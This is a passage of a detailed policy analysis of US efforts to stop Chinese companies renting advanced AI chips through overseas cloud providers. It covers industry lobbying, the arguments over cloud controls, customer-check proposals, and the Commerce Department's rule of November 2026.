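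The lobbying records do not support Banks's figure of $5 million as the amount Nvidia spent on one bill. That figure is almost exactly the $4.97 million Nvidia reported spending in 2025 to lobby on all subjects, according to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026).

Nvidia reported spending $1.46 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, when negotiators dropped the GAIN amendment. That was about $290,000 more than its average for the first three quarters. The filing, as quoted by Quiver Quantitative, lists the amendment by number, along with the Chip Security Act, energy and other issues. Neither the total nor the increase can be read as Nvidia's spending on GAIN, because the total covers other issues and existing staff could have switched to the bill at no extra cost. But a large new campaign on GAIN by Nvidia's own team would probably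 have produced a bigger increase.

Nvidia did not list the Remote Access Security Act in the same filing's trade entry, but had added it by the following quarter, when the House passed the bill. The omission is weak evidence that the cloud bill mattered less to Nvidia than GAIN in late 2025, since Nvidia could have lobbied on the cloud proposal under the general heading of the defence bill.

Nvidia named five lobbyists in its report for early 2026, so Banks's "dozens of lobbyists" is plausible only if the count included people outside the company's own staff. Hired firms file separately and name their own lobbyists.

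The table compares the evidence in the two cases.

| Evidence | Cloud proposals before AP's story | GAIN AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's public position | ITI wanted changes | Nvidia and ITI opposed the measure; Microsoft and Amazon supported it |
| White House's position | Unclear | Opposed, and lobbied against it |
| Change in the text | Lawler's bill became narrower between April and September 2025 | The measure was in the Senate package in September 2025 but not in the final bill |
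| Participant's account | General remarks by Wyden and Smith about the industry's money | Banks said Nvidia pressed him to abandon the bill |

Even with GAIN, Nvidia's influence is difficult to separate from the White House's. Republican leaders had good reason to listen to a Republican president, whatever Nvidia spent. But the White House could not dictate the contents of the bill. MeriTalk notes that the final text also omitted a measure Trump wanted, which would have overridden state AI laws. It is reasonable to call the removal of GAIN a lobbying success for Nvidia, as long as this does not imply that Nvidia achieved it alone.

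### Lobbying for chip controls in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Their spending was up 22% from the second quarter and nearly 60% from a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. These totals cover all their federal lobbying, so they do not measure spending against chip controls.

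Anthropic lobbied on chip controls and sided with those who wanted stricter ones. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this is not true of chip controls.

Anthropic's filings alone do not show its position. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that the company listed export controls, military procurement, energy and other subjects in the first quarter. It spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, about twice its spending in the third quarter of 2025. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials from the White House and Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

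Anthropic's position became clear in September, when it left ITI. ITI had asked the Senate and House Armed Services Committees to remove three bills from the 2027 defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act (which would restrict chipmaking equipment). Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) reports that Anthropic left over these bills. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese AI developers that want the chips.

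OpenAI's position on the cloud loophole is harder to determine. Axios reports that the company listed "cloud computing and infrastructure" among its lobbying issues in the first quarter. That could refer to the Remote Access Security Act or just as easily to building data centres in the United States.

Advocacy groups organised their own campaign. In June 2026 FDD Action, a foreign policy organisation that works directly with members of Congress and their staff, led a letter from more than 20 national security experts, former officials and heads of advocacy groups. The letter asked congressional leaders to put five measures in the defence bill, including the Remote Access Security Act (FDD Action, *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions*, 2026).

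A week later FDD Action published a separate endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which called the loophole "dangerous". The group also appears as a client in the federal lobbying database. Its lobbyists would not belong in AP's count of tech lobbyists, but a broader count of everyone who worked on the bill could easily include them.

### Lobbying against chip controls in 2026

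The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly opposed the Chip Security Act. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), chief executive John Neuffer said the association could not support "blanket mandates" for untested security features on chips. He added that its members opposed the illegal diversion of their chips. The association's stated objection was to the method of control, as in ITI's letter on the cloud bill.

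On 29 September, Politico reported that Nvidia and AMD had increased their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce Department officials in the preceding weeks (summarised in Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The companies wanted the administration to ask lawmakers to remove or soften the chip provisions in the 2027 defence bill, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the Senate had added in July.

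A similar approach had worked against GAIN, but this time more lobbying money did not keep the measures out. By 3 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three bills that ITI wanted removed, although negotiators had softened the MATCH Act's rules on servicing equipment.

Two days earlier, on 1 December, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped to run a larger campaign. It cost nearly $10.5 million and aimed to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter helped to direct lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he had long been a board member. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026) adds that he oversees Nvidia's government affairs team from its California headquarters.

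Pritchard could not fully reconcile the CBS figure with the public filings. Nvidia's $4.97 million for 2025 accounts for less than half of it, and another $3.7 million has no explanation in the filings. The remaining $1.8 million or so may be the Semiconductor Industry Association's own lobbying. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) reported $450,000 for the first quarter of 2026, or $1.8 million a year at that rate.

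If the CBS total includes the association's spending, calling the whole amount Nvidia's would be misleading. The association has other members, and its 2024 filing shows how much of its lobbying concerned subjects such as taxes and immigration. The unexplained $3.7 million could be an error or spending that the disclosure rules do not cover. Either way, CBS described a campaign about selling chips, so its total is not an estimate of what the industry spent to protect the renting of chips through the cloud.

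Teter's personal role may matter more than the amount. CBS's sources said that he spoke to government officials several times a day, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Neither Teter nor Huang is among the five lobbyists in Nvidia's report for early 2026. Their omission may be legal, because an executive who spends less than 20% of his time on lobbying does not have to be listed. A count of registered lobbyists can therefore include a junior employee who briefly worked on a bill and leave out the chief executive who discussed it with the Speaker of the House.

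## The arguments for and against controlling cloud access

Supporters of cloud controls argue that a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip should not be able to rent it. Opponents mostly predict that customers would switch to Chinese chips, that US agencies would lose a source of intelligence, that China would retaliate, or that cloud providers could not carry out the necessary checks. The BIS rule of November 2026 has begun to test some of these predictions. Harm to host countries appeared within days, but there is little sign so far of a large switch to Chinese chips.

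### Is renting a chip the same as buying it?

In the House debate of January 2026, printed in the Congressional Record, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Democrats had made the same argument. ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* quotes Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's commerce secretary, as saying the government had to think about "closing down that avenue" for training models on chips in American data centres.

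The main reply is that a provider can end a rental at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after it is sold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that regulating remote access to chips is more precise than limiting their sale, because the government can control the quantity of computing power and suspend access when it chooses. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* adds that a cloud provider can distinguish between customers in China, whereas the chip controls cover the whole country.

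Chips are hard to track once a seller has shipped them, even outside China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly helped smuggle servers to China and put non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in their place to fool inspectors. Engineers have proposed chips that would slow down or stop working unless someone renewed a digital licence, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

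Renting does differ from buying, but that is a poor reason to leave renting unregulated. The government can cut off a customer only if it has the legal power to do so and knows who the customer is. Egan and Heim made their point in support of regulation. Ending a rental also does not undo training that has already happened, because the customer can download and keep the finished model.

The consistency argument has a limit too. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the United States was sending "mixed signals" about its goals by reopening sales of Nvidia's H200 to China while Congress moved to restrict remote access. According to King, H200 licences reportedly allow up to 75,000 chips per customer, while rentals had no such cap and included the stronger Blackwell chips. Consistency would therefore justify limiting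 rentals to roughly what Chinese companies can get a licence to buy, but not banning them completely.

### Does access create dependence or competition?

According to Tan, Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to US technology. Developers write and tune their software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another company's chips takes work. Critics answer that access gives Chinese developers time to catch up. If Chinese developers could match American models sooner, and perhaps more cheaply, they could take customers from the American companies that spent billions developing those models.

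Both effects can happen at once, so the question is which is larger. There is good evidence that Chinese developers are short of computing power, and rented chips make a large difference to developers this constrained. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour that included Moonshot's headquarters, concludes that shortages are holding back Chinese AI and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese industry. King estimates that in 2026 China will own less than 5% as much computing power as the US, and thinks that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's total.

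But developers can also improve models without more chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier US rules. According to the paper, Chinese developers adapted by building efficient models and better software. DeepSeek's example supports both sides of the debate, since the company was catching up but still relied on Nvidia chips.

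Beijing also limits how much loyalty Nvidia can win. According to Tan, the Chinese government has required tech companies to use more domestic chips, and its response to the offer of H200s was lukewarm. Tan suggests that renting chips abroad may be part of the reason, because Beijing has less need to buy American chips if its companies can use better ones there. If so, renting keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's technology but weakens the US government's bargaining position.

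### Would customers switch to Chinese chips?

Some analysts worry that controls would push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese suppliers. Checking customers costs money, and Tan suggests that foreign owners might prefer Chinese chips that come without this obligation. The region's co-location market, in which companies rent space, power and cooling for their own servers, should grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Tan thinks that if data centres there moved away from American chips, they might also move away from American technical standards and rules on data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that severe restrictions on AI tend to send demand to providers outside Western rules when there is no supervised alternative.

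The current shortage of Chinese chips is a strong point against this argument. Tan describes the shortage of chips available for export as severe, which would make it hard for a data centre in Malaysia to get them.

The first reports after the November rule describe delays and possible cancellations. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. In Malaysia, a Shanghai-based source who had managed a data centre project told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The source also said that operators had sometimes reserved far more electricity than they needed, to lock in the price. Some of the contracted capacity might therefore never have been used anyway.

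Chinese customers have other options, including smuggled chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The US Justice Department has since broken up the network. Moonshot's reported rental of servers inside China suggests that chips there cost far more, but a company with no legal alternative might pay the higher price.

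*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also raises the possibility that customers will move to cloud providers in countries with weaker rules. This is a serious problem for a law that covers only American providers, but less so for export controls, which can apply to US chips in any country. Under such controls, a Chinese customer would need to find a provider that uses other chips or is willing to break the rules.

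The risk that foreign data centres will switch to Chinese chips is therefore small while the shortage lasts, but it could grow. Controls give Chinese companies and their government another reason to invest in domestic chips, and if production expands enough to supply data centres abroad, the owners will be able to switch.

### Would US agencies lose a source of intelligence?

Tan suggests Washington may have left cloud rentals unregulated partly because they let it see what Chinese tech companies were doing. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. Providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, but they are technically able to.

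This argument is strongest for American cloud companies. Most of the rentals that journalists have traced involve Indonesian, Japanese or Singaporean companies, which US agencies cannot order to hand over records the way they can American ones. But a strict control could leave the government with less information if it pushed customers towards smuggled chips in China, which involve no foreign provider.

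The public has no way of knowing how much US agencies learn from rentals. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, cites Shenzhen University, which used restricted A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. The public learned of this only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. This suggests that the government had no routine system for finding such customers, though an intelligence agency may have known about the university and kept quiet.

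ChinaTalk argues that the government should be able to look into cloud providers' operations even if it does not restrict them. Mandatory reporting would allow this while letting the rentals continue. But some Chinese customers would probably leave if they knew their provider was reporting to Washington, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave.

### Bargaining power and Chinese retaliation

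One argument for waiting is that threatening controls can be more useful than imposing them. Tan writes that the United States could impose cloud controls quickly if Chinese AI became more dangerous, but "can pull this lever only once". Supporters of controls reply that unrestricted renting weakens the American position, since a licence to buy an H200 is worth less to a company that can rent a better chip. They also think the legal authority alone has some value, because the government could threaten to use it.

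The United States could use control over cloud access as leverage more than once. In 2025, it extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in products such as magnets, and within months the two governments suspended these measures under a one-year truce. The United States could likewise require licences for cloud rentals and then suspend the requirement as part of a deal, but it could not reverse the preparations that Chinese companies make when they expect to lose access, such as switching to domestic chips.

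The 2025 dispute also shows that the risk of retaliation is real. By Tan's figures, China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the US defence industry depends. The day after BIS announced its November rule, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. It promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before a summit between Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

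Concern about China's reaction may already have affected enforcement. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (AP, published by ABC News, 2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations. But the approaching summit did not stop BIS from issuing its cloud rule on the day Trump left for Asia.

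### Can a provider tell who its customer is?

Any control on cloud rentals depends on know-your-customer checks. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required both US providers and foreign companies that resell their services to carry out these checks, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2024). Tan points out that a customer could still rent through an anonymous shell company, hide its location with a virtual private network or divide its work among several data centres.

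Avellar and Grunewald's paper has the most detailed recent proposals. Grunewald works at IAPS, and the paper covers measures that the government could introduce within about a year. For high-risk customers, a company would collect:

- the customer's legal name, registration number and address;
- its parent companies, owners and their shareholdings;
- the names of its senior executives and directors;
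- the intended use and location of the computing power;
- a declaration that it will not use the chips for military purposes or weapons of mass destruction.

The company would then screen these names against US government lists of restricted parties and submit a standard form to BIS online. Avellar and Grunewald designed this check for companies that sell chips, but a cloud provider could ask for the same information. The table compares the check with three related measures from the paper.

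| Measure | How it would work | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer checks | The seller collects the information above and screens the customer | Medium | Commercial databases can miss complicated ownership |
| Audits of customer checks | Accredited auditors confirm that sellers did the checks properly | Medium | A seller might not report a customer that should have triggered an audit |
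| Comparison of declared use with business activity | An auditor compares the customer's stated purpose with public records | Low | A front company can have a business that plausibly needs many chips |
| Computing audits | Cloud providers report how much computing power each customer used | Medium | A customer can split its work among providers |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgments, not test results. "Medium" means that a sophisticated customer could still get around the measure.

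These measures would also require more work from BIS, which already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close its resource gap. They would hand much of the checking to private auditors, although the United States has no system yet for accrediting them.

Compliance costs may also favour the largest cloud companies, which can spread them over more customers. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls Microsoft Regulatory Capture Oracle Tears* alleged that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was designed to benefit Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign and smaller providers.

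### Can a provider separate training from ordinary use?

Most cloud customers do nothing that would concern BIS, so many proposals apply only above a certain amount of computing power. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that would change over time so that it covered the developers of the most advanced models and few others. Providers would keep records on these customers and report the high-risk ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by requiring providers to record all use, refuse to supply unverified customers above the threshold, and let regulators inspect their customer records, usage logs and system settings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews similar ideas, including a requirement for providers to report how much computing power each developer uses.

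Measuring each customer's use of computing power should not be difficult. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, argue that providers can already monitor and limit this use through ordinary billing. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilization and the time they ran. A provider that could not measure utilization could assume a standard value or estimate it from the chips' electricity use. Providers would report the totals twice a year.

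The chips INF Tech rented could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which would exceed a quarterly threshold of 10²⁵ but not one of 10²⁶. If INF Tech divided its work equally among three providers, each would record about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the lower threshold. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They do not recommend a particular threshold.

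A threshold can also apply to the capacity a customer has at any moment instead of the total work the customer does. BIS's November rule does this, with a limit of 12 million in total processing performance for certain access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A capacity limit is easier to apply before a contract begins, because nobody has to wait for usage records.

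Neither kind of threshold reveals what the customer is doing. A company that answers millions of users' questions can use as much computing power as one that trains a new model. To tell them apart, a provider would need to examine the customer's activity more closely or trust what the customer says about it.

The article in Issues in Science and Technology rejects the objection that customer checks amount to surveillance, because the government would learn who the customers are but would not see their private content. It compares the checks with those that banks perform. The comparison is convincing for identity checks but less so if providers must also look for training runs, because they would have to inspect activity that they currently say they leave alone.

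Tan suggests avoiding the problem by restricting cloud access to only those chips that customers could not legally buy, since video streaming and data storage do not need them. BIS could begin with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, audit other customers above a threshold, and closely examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train a frontier model. This would spare most customers, but a frontier-scale limit could miss a developer like INF Tech. It would also do little about weapons research, which Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge may not need unusually large amounts of computing power.

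### The objections of host countries

Cloud controls affect countries outside the dispute between the US and China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip imports by countries such as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). The November 2026 rule puts more of the burden on a few countries, including Malaysia, which has a lot to lose.

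Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor in the country, followed by China and Singapore. Thailand Business News (2026) estimates in *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline* that 32% to 63% of Southeast Asia's data centre capacity has links to China.

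Lenders reacted before BIS issued the rule. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* on 13 November that bankers estimated about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped. The Megaspeed investigation was in the news at the time, so the new controls may not be the only cause.

Malaysia's government has both cooperated and protested. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that data centres should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, his ministry arranged for data centres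 to be told not to host or serve the company or its listed affiliates.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating, saying in an interview that Malaysia would keep working with Chinese companies and was not taking sides (The Straits Times, *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties*, 2026). On 1 December he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Five days later, The Straits Times reported that he had told two ministers to meet chipmakers because the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of jobs (*Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

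Anwar's distinction may have little practical effect. Garcia Herrero (2026) explains in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Malaysia can welcome Chinese or European investors, but Nvidia still needs Washington's permission to supply them.

The US government holds that "the law follows the goods", so its rules still apply to American chips abroad. In theory, a country that buys the chips accepts this condition. But Malaysia approved much of the investment before the condition covered renting, and it cannot easily find enough advanced chips elsewhere.

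### What more data could settle

Several of these disagreements continue partly because the relevant figures are private or do not exist yet.

| Question | Data that would help | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| How much does renting help Chinese developers? | Computing power rented by each Chinese customer, and the share used for training | Cloud providers |
| Are data centres switching to Chinese chips? | The chips that new data centres in Southeast Asia install | Data centre owners and chipmakers |
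| Does renting provide useful intelligence? | Findings that depended on cloud providers' records | US intelligence agencies, in classified briefings |
| Do customer checks work, and at what cost? | The share of test front companies that pass, and providers' spending on compliance | BIS, auditors and cloud providers |
| What do host countries lose? | Cancelled projects and lost jobs | Host governments and banks |

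The effect on bargaining with Beijing is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what Beijing would have done under a different American policy. Data cannot settle the argument over sovereignty either, since Malaysia could object to American control over its data centres even if the rule cost it nothing.

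## The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of the cloud loophole on 19 November 2026, without waiting for Congress. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. A Chinese company can still rent a small cluster without a licence, and probably a large one inside the United States. In other cases, BIS can grant a licence.

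The rule also introduced new licence requirements for five countries, tightened the checks on factories that make advanced chips, and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" or "SI", following an executive order on terminology.

### A licence for the hardware

Since 2009 BIS had held that a company renting out computing power was providing a service and exporting nothing. The new rule mostly works around that position by regulating the chips themselves. Anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it is going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

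This deals with new shipments, but thousands of chips were already in data centres abroad. BIS covered those using its power over in-country transfers, which include changes in an item's end use. BIS now treats it as a transfer when a data centre that already has its chips starts renting significant computing power to a Chinese company, even though the chips don't move or change owner. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

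The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that BIS has "materially" narrowed its old position without entirely reversing it. An American company can still let foreign customers use ordinary software on its servers without a licence, but the owner of an advanced AI chip must now consider who will use it.

BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because exporters already needed a licence to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. That understates the change, because the older requirement depended on who acquired the chips, which a seller can often establish from a contract and a delivery address, whereas the new one depends on who will use them over a network, perhaps through an intermediary or years after the sale.

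The rule covers AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters cannot avoid it by building a controlled chip into a foreign-made server, because the rule applies however small the server's share of US content is.

### What counts as "significant"

Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million in aggregate total processing performance. To calculate this, one adds up the performance scores of all the chips to which the customer has access:

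**aggregate performance = number of chips × total processing performance of each chip**

An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so a customer would need about 760 of them to exceed the limit. If a B200 is 2.5 times as powerful, the limit is about 300 chips. At the price Indosat paid for the servers it rented to INF Tech, 300 Blackwell chips would cost around $13 million.

The larger deals that journalists have traced far exceed this limit. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are more than seven times the limit, and the 5,000 B200s that Datasection bought for Osaka are about 16 times the limit.

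A provider may not be able to avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and that the industry consider sending comments on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together.

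BIS is less clear about whether it adds together the computing power provided to different customers. In one passage it describes computing power provided to "an entity" from the listed countries, and in another to "companies". If a data centre rents 200 B200s to each of two unrelated Chinese start-ups, each start-up is below the limit, but together they are above it. A cautious provider would probably count both, and might turn away the second start-up as a result.

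### Who has to apply, and how BIS decides

For a new shipment, the exporter or re-exporter applies for the licence, not the Chinese customer. If the data centre changes customers later, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must apply. An Indonesian telecoms company that has never exported anything could therefore have to apply for a licence.

The rule depends on "knowledge", which again includes awareness of a high probability. BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. These checks go further than the licence requirement, which depends on the location of the headquarters. A Singaporean company with a Chinese minority shareholder would not trigger the requirement for that reason alone, but a provider would have to look into the shareholder to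 be sure.

Datasection's reported arrangement with Tencent shows how the new rule could apply. Selling through a Tokyo intermediary does not avoid the rule, because indirect access counts. After the press reports about Tencent, a company that supplied more chips to Datasection could not easily claim ignorance, although it might have a contract or written assurance to the contrary.

BIS will consider applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary tries to buy the chips. The policy is also, at least on paper, more lenient than the one for direct sales to China. In January, BIS (2026) limited case-by-case review of those sales to chips up to roughly the H200's level, but its summary of the November policy mentions no ceiling for rentals. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to rent a Blackwell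 chip that it would have almost no chance of buying. In practice the difference may be small, since BIS can refuse applications under either policy.

The licence requirement has one exception by type of use, for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasoned that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The exception could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, which both depend on recommendations and are among the Chinese companies that reportedly rent the most computing power.

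A customer can use the same chips to run a recommender system and, later that day, to train a language model. A provider that relied on the exception would therefore have to trust the customer's description of the work or inspect the work itself.

### When the rule took effect

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Its 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before that date. Two news reports misstated the timing in different ways. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said that the rule would take effect in 90 days. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) said that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get a licence.

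| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS released the text |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule took effect for new shipments and new rentals |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments are due |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres with existing Chinese customers above the threshold must have a licence |

Morrison Foerster notes a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments that were already on their way.

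The February deadline is for obtaining a licence, not just applying for one. A data centre that applies promptly could still miss it if BIS is slow, and BIS will receive applications from companies worldwide at the same time.

A data centre that continues without a licence would "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual because the normal penalty for breaking export rules is a fine. BIS may have chosen it because a data centre that continues an old contract makes no new export or transfer, so there is no obvious transaction to punish. The threat is serious for an operator that wants to expand with Nvidia's next chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs for a multi-year contract, although that operator would still want replacements when chips fail.

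Morrison Foerster also says the rule contains "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Those claims could matter if BIS tried to penalise an operator for past rentals, despite the assurance it gave bona fide operators in May 2026.

### Five countries with their own licence requirement

The rule separately requires a licence to supply advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that the chips might end up with unauthorised users. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

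The rule excludes companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this exclusion as conditional on the companies filing monthly reports. Morrison Foerster specifies that the reporting duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, which will often be the supplier rather than the American company receiving them.

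The exclusion does not cover the rule on renting. Microsoft could receive chips at a data centre in Malaysia without the new country licence, but a supplier that knew Microsoft planned to rent a significant amount of that computing power to Alibaba would still need a licence. American providers therefore have an advantage over local ones in getting chips, but not in serving large Chinese customers.

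For locally owned data centres, the country requirement may matter more than the rule on renting. BIS can now attach conditions to a licence in Malaysia, so it can make approval depend on who will use the chips, even if the customer would be below the 12 million threshold.

BIS also threatened governments that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, additional licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could add the people and companies involved to the Entity List or temporarily cut off their access to US exports. Import restrictions would be much less targeted than chip licences, since they could hurt exporters in Malaysia or Thailand that have no connection with data centres.

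### Chip factories and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips might design its own and have them made in another country. BIS had already required chipmakers to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country subject to the chip licence requirements. The requirement also affects companies that package finished chips. BIS wanted more oversight of companies that use "production capabilities in third countries".

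The rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS promised to. This restored the earlier licence requirements based on a chip's destination. It also removed the controls on AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster explains. BIS kept the broad reach of its rule on foreign-made products, under which US controls can apply to a chip made in Taiwan wherever it is sent. Without that reach, BIS would have had trouble applying the new requirement to most Nvidia chips, since they are made outside the United States.

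### Three rentals under the new rule

Suppose a Shanghai start-up wants to rent 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia. Whether the rule allows this depends on whether the chips are already there and whether the start-up is already a customer.

| Situation | Who needs a licence | If the rental were below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships new chips for the start-up | The supplier, because of both the destination and the end use | The supplier, because of the destination |
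| The data centre moves installed chips from a Japanese customer to the start-up | The data centre's owner or operator | Probably nobody |
| The data centre was already serving the start-up before 19 November | The data centre, by 17 February 2027 | Probably nobody |

The country requirement also covers transfers within Malaysia, so even a small rental there could need a licence if BIS treated every new tenant as a new end user. BIS is unlikely to have meant this, because the 12 million threshold would then have very little effect in Malaysia.

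**A Chinese company rents inside the United States.** The rule almost certainly does not apply if the same start-up rents its chips from a data centre in Virginia. Only an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country triggers the licence requirement, and a chip that stays in Virginia undergoes none of these. BIS did write that the control covers data centres "wherever located", which could suggest otherwise, but elsewhere in the text it refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres.

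This is probably the largest gap in the rule, given how many rentable AI chips American companies own. The rule could even encourage Chinese companies to move their rentals to the United States, if they would rather accept closer attention from American intelligence agencies than have no chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap.

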